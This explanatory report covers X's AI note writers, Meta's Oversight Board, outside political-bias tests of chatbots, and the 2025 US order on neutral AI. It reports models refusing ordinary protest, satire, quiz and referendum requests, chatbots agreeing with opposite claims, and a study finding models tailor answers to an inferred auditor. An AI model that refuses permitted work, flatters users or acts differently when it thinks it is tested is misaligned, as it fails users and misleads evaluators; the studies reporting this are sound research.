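In September 2025, X began letting outside developers use AI to propose notes. By May 2026, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, eight AI accounts were writing half of all the notes that X showed. Most of their operators were anonymous. In September 2026, X's engineers published a paper on their own AI note writer. DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that the six accounts using it had written 55% of the notes shown that month.

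X's program drafts several notes for a post, discards those that seem unlikely to succeed, and submits the best. It then watches the ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the program wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. They credit AI writers with an 86% rise in the number of notes shown each day. Human volunteers still contribute a good deal, since 30% of posts with a published note had no AI proposal.

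Raters still decide which notes appear, and the AI has to satisfy both sides as a human writer would. But X has regained much of the influence over corrections that it had handed to its users. Its engineers trained the program on notes that people had found helpful, and one component predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note. It passed only 17% of the largest pool of candidate posts on to the writers. This saves volunteers' time, but a program that skips posts where agreement is unlikely may skip many of the most divisive ones, leaving those notes to human volunteers.

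## Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is a panel of about 20 outside experts, including lawyers, academics and journalists, who review some of Meta's hardest decisions and decide whether it was right to remove a post or leave it up. Facebook, as the company was then called, announced the Board in 2018 after a series of scandals. The Board chose its first cases in late 2020, before Meta asked users to correct one another's posts. Unlike Community Notes, the Board can rule when people disagree, and it publishes its reasons. But it depends on Meta for funding, much as IPSO depends on the newspapers it regulates.

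### How Meta separated itself from the Board

Meta pays the Board through a trust, which began with $130 million. The trust agreement, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), makes the trust irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has paid in. In a commentary excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Board's founding co-chairs called the fund "completely independent of Facebook". That fairly described the money already in the trust, but the Board would need Meta to pay again once that money ran out.

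The Oversight Board's charter (2023) divides power as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it | Meta's part |
|---|---|---|
| The Board's budget | Trustees | Funds the trust and appoints the trustees |
| New members | A committee of the Board, with formal appointment by the trustees | Chose the first co-chairs, then picked the other first members jointly with them; can still suggest names |
| Which cases to hear | The Board | Can refer cases, as users can |
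| Whether a post stays up | The Board | Must comply unless this would break the law |
| What the content rules are | Meta | Must consider the Board's advice and report what it did |
| Changes to the charter | A majority of the trustees and of the Board | Must also agree |

Members serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for their decisions, and their pay doesn't depend on how they rule. These rules protect individual members fairly well. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board*, an early critique, raised more concern about the budget and appointments, which the trustees and the company could use to influence the Board's direction. It described open interference as unlikely because discovery would cause a backlash, but some kinds of interference might never come to light.

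The charter requires members with a broad range of backgrounds, and at least one person on each panel must come from the region concerned. Unlike AllSides and Ad Fontes, it doesn't require equal numbers from the left and right. Because the Board can keep a panel's members anonymous, a Republican may not be able to find out whether anyone who shares his politics helped decide a case.

The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy advice does not. If Meta removes an Iranian protester's post saying "death to Khamenei", the Board can order Meta to restore it. Meta must then consider whether it can feasibly do the same for identical posts in a similar context. But the Board can only recommend a change to the rule that led Meta to remove the post. The Board also judges each case by Meta's own policies and values, with particular attention to human rights norms on free expression,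 so Meta writes most of the standard by which it is judged.

### The decision on Donald Trump's suspension

On 6 January 2021, while rioters were inside the US Capitol, President Trump posted a video in which he repeated his false claim that the election was stolen. He told the rioters to go home, but added, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video and a later post in which he referred to "great patriots", and blocked him for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely.

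Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, announced two weeks later that the company was sending the case to the Board. In *Referring Former President Trump's Suspension From Facebook to the Oversight Board* (2021), he promised that nobody at Facebook, including Mark Zuckerberg, could overrule the Board's decision. The company asked whether it had been right to bar Trump indefinitely and how it should handle suspensions of political leaders.

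The Oversight Board's May 2021 ruling, *Former President Trump's suspension*, applied a three-part test from international human rights law, under which a restriction on speech must rest on clear rules, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The Board found that both posts broke Facebook's rule against praising people engaged in violence. To decide whether the suspension was proportionate, it considered the political context, Trump's status, his intent, what he had written, the size of his audience and how imminent the harm was. He had at least 35 million followers on Facebook, and the riot was still going on when he posted. The Board concluded that Facebook was justified in suspending him.

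The suspension's indefinite length failed the first part of the test. Facebook's published rules provided for temporary suspensions and permanent bans, but not for a suspension with no end date and no criteria for lifting it. The Board refused to choose a penalty itself and gave Facebook six months to do so. It accused the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a vague penalty and then asking the Board to resolve the case.

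Trump's side disputed the standard as well as the verdict. A statement submitted for him through the American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative legal group, argued that he had called for peace and that the Board should defer to American law, which strongly protects political speech. The Board replied that the First Amendment does not govern private companies, though it considered the amendment's principles similar in many respects to those it applied. Both sides had seen the same two posts but disagreed about whether telling rioters "we love you" while asking them to leave counted as praise for violence.

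Members of the Board also disagreed with one another. A minority wanted to consider Trump's earlier posts, including "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", and thought he should have to withdraw his praise for the rioters before returning. The published decision includes these views and a long summary of Trump's case, so his supporters could at least see that the Board had considered it.

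The Board also had trouble getting evidence from the company. Facebook refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions and answered two only in part. The questions it did not fully answer included whether the platform's design had amplified Trump's posts and whether politicians had contacted the company about suspending him. The charter entitles the Board only to information "reasonably required" for its decision, and Facebook argued that some questions went beyond this. Like the National News Council and the Press Complaints Commission, the Board could not force the organisation it was judging to hand over evidence.

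### How left and right reacted

Americans had already formed opinions about banning Trump before the ruling, and they were divided by party. In a Pew survey from April 2021, 49% of American adults thought social media companies should ban him permanently and 50% thought they should not. Support for a permanent ban was 81% among Democrats and 11% among Republicans.

Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, accused Facebook of acting like a Democratic campaign group and promised that a Republican majority would rein in big technology companies. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the House committee responsible for the industry, said that Facebook would promote divisive content for profit whether or not Trump was on the platform. Neither man engaged much with the Board's reasoning. *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Initial Suspension of Trump* (Soave, 2021), a report in the libertarian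 magazine *Reason*, pointed out that Facebook had chosen the Board's members.

People who study free speech paid more attention to the Board's argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had asked the Board to delay its ruling until Facebook commissioned an independent study of its own role in the riot. The Board went ahead, but the institute's director still called the decision "thoughtful and persuasive". Hendrix (2021), in *Facebook Oversight Board punts ultimate Trump decision back to Facebook*, was among those frustrated that the Board had left the most important question open. Clegg welcomed the ruling on the company's behalf in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook’s Decision to Suspend Donald Trump’s Accounts* (2021), but noted that the Board had not said how long the penalty should last.

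In June 2021 Facebook set Trump's suspension at two years, and let him return in early 2023. In January 2025, with Trump back in office, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension. The Board had upheld the original decision, but this gave Meta little political protection.

### The Board's record in numbers

In 2021, its first full year, the Board received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, overruling Meta in 14. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 rulings and received over $280 million from the company. That is roughly $1.4 million per ruling, although the money also pays for policy work and the Board may not have spent it all.

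The Board's 70% overruling rate is good evidence that Meta's money did not buy favourable verdicts. It doesn't mean that Meta gets 70% of its decisions wrong, because the Board looks for difficult cases that could affect many others. The rate also doesn't show whether the Board treats left and right alike. That would be hard to test, because most of the Board's influence has been outside the United States, where American party labels are little use.

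The Board's advice may matter more than its rulings. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board had made 317 recommendations since 2021, and 74% of them were "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". But a recommendation in progress may never be finished, and one that describes existing work may have changed nothing. The percentage is accurate but flattering, like IPSO's claim that 68% of its investigations ended well for the complainant.

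Some of the changes were substantial. Meta began telling users which rule they had broken when it removed their posts, and it began labelling content made or altered by AI. An inquiry prompted by the Board led Meta to acknowledge that it had removed too many Palestinian posts in 2021. According to Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. It had also agreed to let the Board review, for the first time, how it disables whole accounts.

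The Board is slow, however. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, a critical assessment from December 2025, found that the Board could take most of a year to decide a case, even one about a post that had credibly incited political violence. By then most people have stopped looking at the post, so a ruling in its author's favor comes too late to affect the argument the post was part of.

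### What the Board did in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta loosened its hate-speech rules and ended its American fact-checking programme. The new rules allowed users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill, for example, and removed some protections for immigrants. Meta also stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking and waited for users to report it.

The Board had no part in the decision. Platformer reports that the announcement blindsided the Board, though its first statement welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reports that critics asked what the Board was for if Meta could make such changes on its own. Paolo Carozza, a law professor and now a co-chair of the Board, said that the Board was already working on the new policy.

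The Board's fuller response came in April, with a set of rulings and 17 recommendations. The Board now complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", a criticism reported in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. It asked Meta to examine whether the changes would do more harm in some countries than in others. But a divided Board upheld Meta's decisions to leave up two posts attacking transgender people, and ordered the company to remove posts containing racist slurs.

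The two sides read these rulings differently. The Daily Wire presented them as the Board's angry reaction to the end of Facebook's censorship, though it reported that the Board had allowed some controversial posts. Platformer called the January statement "bizarrely upbeat" and said the Board had been too timid all year. A Meta spokesperson welcomed the rulings that kept content up and did not mention those that required removals.

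The Board can only apply Meta's rules and advise the company to change them, whereas a constitutional court can strike down a law. The Board can still rule against Meta under the new rules. In a 2026 case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, it found that a deepfake Meta had left up contained hate speech against refugees and ordered its removal. Carozza told Platformer that he had never liked the common comparison of the Board to a supreme court, since it made the Board reluctant to comment on anything outside its cases.

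The Board has since become more willing to speak up. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reported that the Board harshly criticized Meta's handling of deepfake videos. In October 2026, the Board's co-chairs issued a statement on election integrity (Oversight Board, 2026), partly in response to Meta's handling of the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump.

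### Funding and AI in 2026

In 2024, Meta promised the Board at least $30 million a year for three years. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that the company cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop paying after that. Meta was also referring fewer cases, and staff expected layoffs.

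In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza announced in May that the Board had secured enough money to operate through 2028. But Tolomia reported that Meta had not disclosed the amount and had transferred only half of the smaller sum due for 2028 while talks about the Board's future continued.

The Board has not grown much either. It had 20 members when it ruled on Trump, and the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) gives the same number for July 2026. The charter allows up to 40.

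That report was the Board's first study of AI models. Its researchers asked ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, for protest material and political satire about various governments. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) reports that the models were more likely to advise against protesting governments that restricted free speech. They often cited local laws as a reason to refuse, even though the researchers were in Australia, where those laws don't apply. Anthropic's Paired Prompts would probably miss this kind of bias, because it mainly compares left and right in American politics.

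In *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) accepted that the Board's study had found a "real" problem. One article is weak evidence of wider acceptance, and Americans can agree more easily about criticism of authoritarian governments than about abortion or immigration.

The Board also wants to work for AI companies. In October it published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers. In Tech Policy Press, two of its members urged Anthropic to go further in governing itself. When the July study came out, no other company had publicly shown interest in using the Board, and it had no power over the companies whose models it tested.

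The Board would also need to change its legal documents to take on AI companies as clients, and Meta had not moved forward with this by May. Other clients could make the Board less dependent on Meta, but Meta must consent to any change to the charter. According to Platformer, one option under discussion was for the trust to break with Meta and create a new body to serve other platforms.

### Whom the public trusts to judge content

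There seems to be no recent independent poll on how many people know of the Board or trust it. A Platformer journalist's impression was that most Facebook and Instagram users probably had little or no idea that it existed. A survey by Gallup and the Knight Foundation, *Free Expression, Harmful Speech and Censorship in a Digital World* (2020), found that most Americans liked the idea of independent boards to oversee content decisions, but respondents were judging a general description, before the Board had ruled on anything.

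In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions, randomly attributing each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms. The researchers had expected juries to do best, because juries are independent and represent ordinary users.

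But whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. This is discouraging for any institution that hopes to persuade people who dislike its verdicts. McCarthy's and Pallone's reactions to the Trump ruling fit this pattern. The experiment was small, though, and tested only the effect of a label. Participants didn't read a long explanation that took their own side's case seriously, so the results don't show how much one would have helped.

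The Board's supporters put a lot of faith in explanations. In *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, present the Board as a model for other companies. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has followed the Board since its creation, told Platformer that its decisions were more rigorous than she had expected. She also valued it as a place where civil society groups could make their case openly instead of looking for a personal connection to someone at Facebook. But she gave it a C overall and thought generous pay made some members less willing to challenge Meta.

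Meta's funding seems to have had little effect on how the Board rules on individual posts, but the suspicion that it influences the Board is harder to dismiss where the Board has stayed silent. Platformer lists several revelations from 2025 on which the Board had made no public comment by December, including rules that let Meta's chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. The Board's narrow remit and court-like habits may explain this silence just as well as its funding does. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the Board publishes reasons for its rulings but not for staying silent.

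In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek describes the Board as a body with real influence that "exists at the whim of its creator". The talks over its funding have made that dependence more concrete. Many of the lawyers and campaigners who read the Board's decisions respect it for its careful reasoning, including some who wanted a different result, but that reasoning has not won enough public support to make Meta hesitate to close it.

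## Outside tests that reach different verdicts on the same chatbots

Newspapers, academics, a think tank and a start-up have run their own political tests on the leading chatbots. Their results are hard to reconcile with the companies' scores or with one another. Recent Claude models score 95% or more for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, but The Washington Post found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers. Elon Musk's Grok was the most left-wing chatbot in one study and the only right-leaning one in another. Some of the disagreement arises because companies updated their models between tests. Much of the rest comes from differences in what testers counted as neutral and how they asked the questions.

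### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 the Post asked six AI models 30 political questions that researchers had designed. It limited each answer to 30 words and turned personalisation off. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results:

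| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Under this method, an answer is neutral if it includes an argument from each side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Such questions depend heavily on values, so evidence alone can't explain the one-sided answers. These answers would probably lose points on OpenAI's own test too.

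The method worked less well for other questions. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that conquest could strengthen the economy. The other models presumably got a "left-leaning" label for opposing something that most Republicans also oppose.

Mediaite called Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced". Grok gave nearly equal numbers of left-only and right-only answers, but it gave both sides only 27% of the time, less often than Claude or even Arya, which Gab built to be conservative. A single answer from Grok was more likely to be one-sided than a single answer from Claude. Which of the two is more neutral depends on whether neutrality is judged in each answer or across all of them.

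### What changed when a critic reran the test

A critic who thought the Post had exaggerated the bias reran its experiment on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then posted the results and code on an online forum. Each row below removes another part of the Post's set-up:

| Set-up | GPT-5.5, left-leaning only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | About 80% | 38% |
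| No 30-word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post's system prompt had also asked for ninth-grade language, no first person and no title for "the essay". The critic suspected that the word "essay" encouraged the models to argue for one side, although the effect was within the margin of error. Few people give a chatbot such instructions, so 34% is probably a better guide than 80% to how often GPT-5.5's users would see an answer that leaves out one side.

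For the last row, the critic kept only the questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The published percentages imply that 19 of the 30 questions remained, and that GPT-5.5 had given left-only answers to about two thirds of the dropped ones. Excluding the question about conquest is easy to defend, but the 30% threshold is also a choice, and a higher or lower one would have produced a different score.

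The critic then had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, grade the answers more strictly, looking for a preference as well as for missing arguments. On the surviving questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. A third measure rated each answer's overall leaning. It put 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left. Claude was even-handed in 81.1% of its answers. So 16% of the same GPT-5.5 answers counted as biased when the grader looked for a missing argument, and 73% did when it looked for a visible preference.

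These figures also have a weakness, because the graders came from the two companies whose models they were judging. The critic compared their grades with each other, with Gemini's and with samples graded by hand. The grades mostly agreed, but as with Anthropic's graders, agreement doesn't make the judgments fair.

The critic also argued that some of the remaining lean came from chatbots following the evidence. Before Trump, most Republicans cited research showing that tariffs tend to do harm, and a chatbot that cites it now may look left-wing because the party has changed its position.

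Readers objected to both methods. One pointed out that the Post would have scored a chatbot as balanced if it mentioned both sides every time, even if it chose the left-wing policy whenever a user asked it to decide. Another said bias mattered more in questions that were not openly political. This reader believed chatbots resist evidence against feminist positions, and suggested testing whether they follow evidence and logic equally far in both directions. The goal itself was also questioned, since a chatbot that always lands exactly in the middle might be biased towards centrism.

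### What Americans of both parties saw

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let the public define bias. According to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), they asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions in their 2025 study, on subjects including school vouchers, tariffs and whether Russia is an ally. The Post's test also had 30 questions, including one about Russia as an ally, so it may have used much the same set.

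According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of chatbots' answers. They saw two answers at a time, without the models' names, and said whether one, both or neither was biased and in which direction.

On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. People saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with four times the slant of Google's, and xAI's as the second most slanted. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that people saw OpenAI's o3 as leaning towards the Democrats on 27 topics and as neutral on three.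 It also reports that they saw an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as leaning towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three and neither way on 21.

The Democrats' judgments are the most persuasive part of the study. Democrats mostly saw a slant in their own side's favour, the opposite of what the hostile media effect would predict. However, a Democrat who says an answer leans left may still think it is right.

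In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reported a later round of the research, covering models released by late summer 2025. Grok was now the most left-leaning model, and Gemini was the only major one without a noticeable slant. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw some in three of the five models. Partisans rated answers that leaned their own way higher than their opponents did, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest. This is more encouraging than Stray and colleagues' finding that many conservatives preferred a one-sided answer on abortion, though the two studies asked different questions.

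Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tried telling the models to be neutral. The answers then used more words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides". People saw less slant in these answers, especially Republicans, and said they trusted them more. A short instruction can therefore make a chatbot seem less biased, but part of the improvement may come from its cautious tone. If a chatbot hedged about who paid for the 2025 tariffs, supporters of the tariffs might find it more neutral but learn less from it. Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea", and he accepts that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong.

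The study also casts doubt on automated grading. Hall writes that AI models' judgments of political bias often differ from those of Americans. He praises Anthropic and OpenAI for their methods but argues that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves, which he compares to students marking their own exams. But surveys on this scale are too expensive to run often. Hall hopes companies will one day train models to predict what the public would say, but he says models can't yet do this accurately.

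### NewsBench and its expert judges

Forum AI, a start-up whose founders include former journalists, worked with former cabinet officials, congressional leaders, economists, journalists and national security veterans from both parties to define what makes a good answer to a question about the news. It then adjusted AI graders until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes how these graders assessed 12,542 answers that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok gave to 3,136 prompts.

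Almost a quarter of the answers failed on neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times. Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. These ratios show the direction of the failures, not how common they were, so a chatbot that rarely failed could still have a very lopsided ratio.

One prompt stated that voter ID laws protect democracy, and a paired prompt stated that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both statements, and Grok took the conservative position both times. Claude and Gemini engaged with both statements without endorsing either. Forum AI failed ChatGPT on both prompts, but Anthropic's grader might have passed ChatGPT's two answers if they were equally helpful.

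The widely reported figure from NewsBench was worse. Forum AI said an answer about the midterm elections had a 90% chance of a material flaw, meaning a factual error, a partisan lean, a poor source or some combination. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Across all subjects, under a quarter of answers failed on neutrality and about 15% cited media controlled by a foreign state. These three rates add up to only about 75%, even if no answer had more than one of the faults. Either election answers did much worse than average on neutrality or sources, or the 90% includes milder faults, such as citing a commercial website, which over 45% of all answers did.

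NewsBench has the advantage of testing accuracy and neutrality separately. About 9% of ChatGPT's answers contained an error, compared with 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. ChatGPT was therefore the most accurate chatbot, but it also had the most lopsided neutrality failures. A user who cared mainly about facts would choose a different chatbot from one who cared mainly about balance.

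The 86% agreement is also weaker than it looks. If it applies to neutrality, where about a quarter of answers failed, correcting for chance gives a score of about 0.63, a little above the 0.55 for Claude and GPT-5 on Anthropic's test. A consensus can hide disagreement between the Republican and Democratic experts, and former officials may not reassure people who distrust the political establishment.

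Forum AI, which describes its technology as proprietary, has a commercial interest in the results because poor results for chatbots strengthen the case for outside evaluators. Hall, who advises Forum AI, made that case in its *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* early in 2026, when federal agencies were about to update their rules for buying AI. He argued that neither the government nor AI companies were well placed to judge political answers, and he presented Forum AI as the independent alternative.

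Forum AI is less detached than a university, though this doesn't make NewsBench's findings wrong. In the same article, Hall wrote that leading chatbots mostly gave balanced answers about the war in Iran. His description and the later 90% figure could both be accurate, because a balanced answer can still contain a wrong date or a bad source.

### Votes in parliament and political quizzes

Another approach is to make a chatbot vote and compare its choices with those of real parties. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, gave models 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's. The models could answer only "for" or "against", except on the Spanish motions, where they could also abstain. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and centre-left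 parties and least with the far right.

Using every parliamentary motion from a given period avoids the suspicion that researchers picked slanted questions. But the parties' votes may reflect tactics as well as political views. A chatbot that tends to say yes will also agree most with the parties that supported the most motions, whatever its politics.

Chen and colleagues' second experiment didn't require them to decide where the political centre was. They told the models that a particular party had proposed a motion, and changed only the party's name. Support tended to fall when the party was on the right, and the effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. The main limitation is that they tested small or old models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the results are weak evidence about today's chatbots.

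Political quizzes are the most common outside test. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports on a think tank's test of seven chatbots in late 2025. The researchers used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and Pew's 16-question typology quiz, and pressed the chatbots up to five times if they refused to answer. Gemini refused every question, and most of those that answered leaned left. Grok scored further right on the Political Compass than it had in earlier research, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

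Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost everything and landed at the far-right end of Pew's scale. In the Post's test the following June, half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Gab may have changed the model between the tests, but a chatbot can also pick conservative options on a quiz and make left-leaning arguments when it has to explain an issue. Even on the quizzes, Arya's answers to 42.5% of the questions varied when Brookings repeated them.

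Small changes to a quiz can also affect the result. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave the Political Compass to eight models in 14 languages and 300 set-ups. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly affected their scores.

Who appears to be asking matters even more. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models on 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. When the user gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the user began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the user was introduced as a progressive Democrat, the share was between 85% and 93%.

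Törnberg and Schimmel think the models infer who is testing them and adjust their answers to suit that person. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. The models might also have treated the introduction as an instruction to answer like a Republican, though the researchers doubt that this fully explains the results.

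Their results still show a left lean by default. The answers changed little when the user claimed to be a student, a retiree or an ordinary American. Someone who never mentions politics may therefore get left-leaning answers, while an open conservative gets quite different ones.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared how chatbots answered a quiz for Swiss parliamentary candidates with how they voted on Swiss referendums. On the quiz, eight leading models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats four points more than with the Centre party. When he gave them official summaries of 48 real referendums and told them to vote yes or no, they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Gemini refused 98% of the time, so he left it out.

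Barmettler concludes that the models' left-wing bias may not extend to concrete decisions. But GPT-5.4 matched Swiss voters' decision in 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 closest. The votes took place between 2021 and 2026, so the model may have memorized many of the results, in which case its centrism partly reflects how the Swiss voted.

In the same experiment, Grok voted no on 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. A tester who used only one side's proposals would have wrongly concluded that Grok favored the other side.

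AI graders can add their own slant. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had chatbots act out political dilemmas and used three AI models to score their responses from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight chatbots averaged between about 25 and 39. But the graders also scored a deliberately balanced answer at 15.5, so perhaps half of the apparent lean came from the scoring.

### How people used the results

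The Post compared its findings with the companies' promises and President Trump's order that AI models be neutral. Mediaite described them as a "huge liberal bias". Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that the political scientist Ian Bremmer drew attention to them. Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, instead asked companies to explain the values behind their models so that people know what they are using (Hindi, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026).

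Google and Anthropic responded to the verdict by telling the Post that they design their models to be balanced. OpenAI, SpaceX, DeepSeek and Gab didn't reply. OpenAI had responded to the earlier study of perceived slant by saying that ChatGPT was not meant "to push particular viewpoints". The Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI, but OpenAI's model came out worst.

Findings also lost their qualifications as they spread. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured how people perceived the models, but Khetan and Khetan cite the study as showing that nearly all the models "exhibited a significant left-leaning bias". Fox Business linked the study to Trump's order, though Grimmer told the outlet that the technology was too new for sweeping regulation.

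| Test | What counts as neutral | Who judges | What it found | Who cited it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | Arguments from both sides in each answer | A reporter | GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers; Gemini gave both sides in 93% | Mediaite, to report a "huge liberal bias"; Budak, to ask companies to disclose their values |
| Rerun of the Post's test | Both sides present, then no visible preference | AI models, with some checks by hand | One-sided answers mostly disappeared, but GPT-5.5 still leaned left | The critic, to dispute the Post's result |
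| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | An answer that people see as unslanted | 10,007 Americans | Both parties saw most models as left-leaning | Fox Business, in connection with Trump's order; Hall, to argue against companies grading themselves |
| NewsBench | What a bipartisan group of experts would call neutral | AI graders matched to the experts | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly failed to the left, Grok to the right | Bloomberg Law, to report problems before the midterms; Forum AI, to argue for independent evaluators |
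| Parliamentary votes | No fixed point; closeness to each party | Parties' recorded votes | Older models were closest to the left and centre-left | Chen and colleagues, to offer an alternative to quizzes |
| Political quizzes | The middle of the quiz's scale | The quiz's scoring rules | Most chatbots leaned left; Grok's position depended on the quiz | Brookings, to call for a shared industry standard |
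| Swiss referendums | No fixed point; closeness to each party | Parties' voting recommendations | Models were closest to the centre | Barmettler, to question what quizzes measure |

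## The US government's rules on politically neutral AI

US government agencies buy chatbots for their own staff, and since July 2025 President Trump has required them to buy only models that are truthful and politically neutral. A company that breaks these rules could lose a contract, not just get the bad publicity that follows a poor result on an outside test such as The Washington Post's. The main rules don't settle how to measure neutrality, so a vendor could pass one test and fail another without knowing which result an agency would accept.

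### The executive order and its two principles

Trump signed the order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking. Models must answer truthfully when users want facts or analysis. They must put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
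- Ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

The order's examples mostly concern race and sex. One AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Vikings in its pictures, and another refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated those of other races. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump complained of "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

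Suppose a government economist asks a chatbot about the 2025 tariffs. The order's truth-seeking principle covers the question of who paid for them, but only its second principle, ideological neutrality, can guide an answer about whether they were worth it. The order does not specify whether a neutral answer should argue both sides, decline to give a verdict or aim for the midpoint between the parties.

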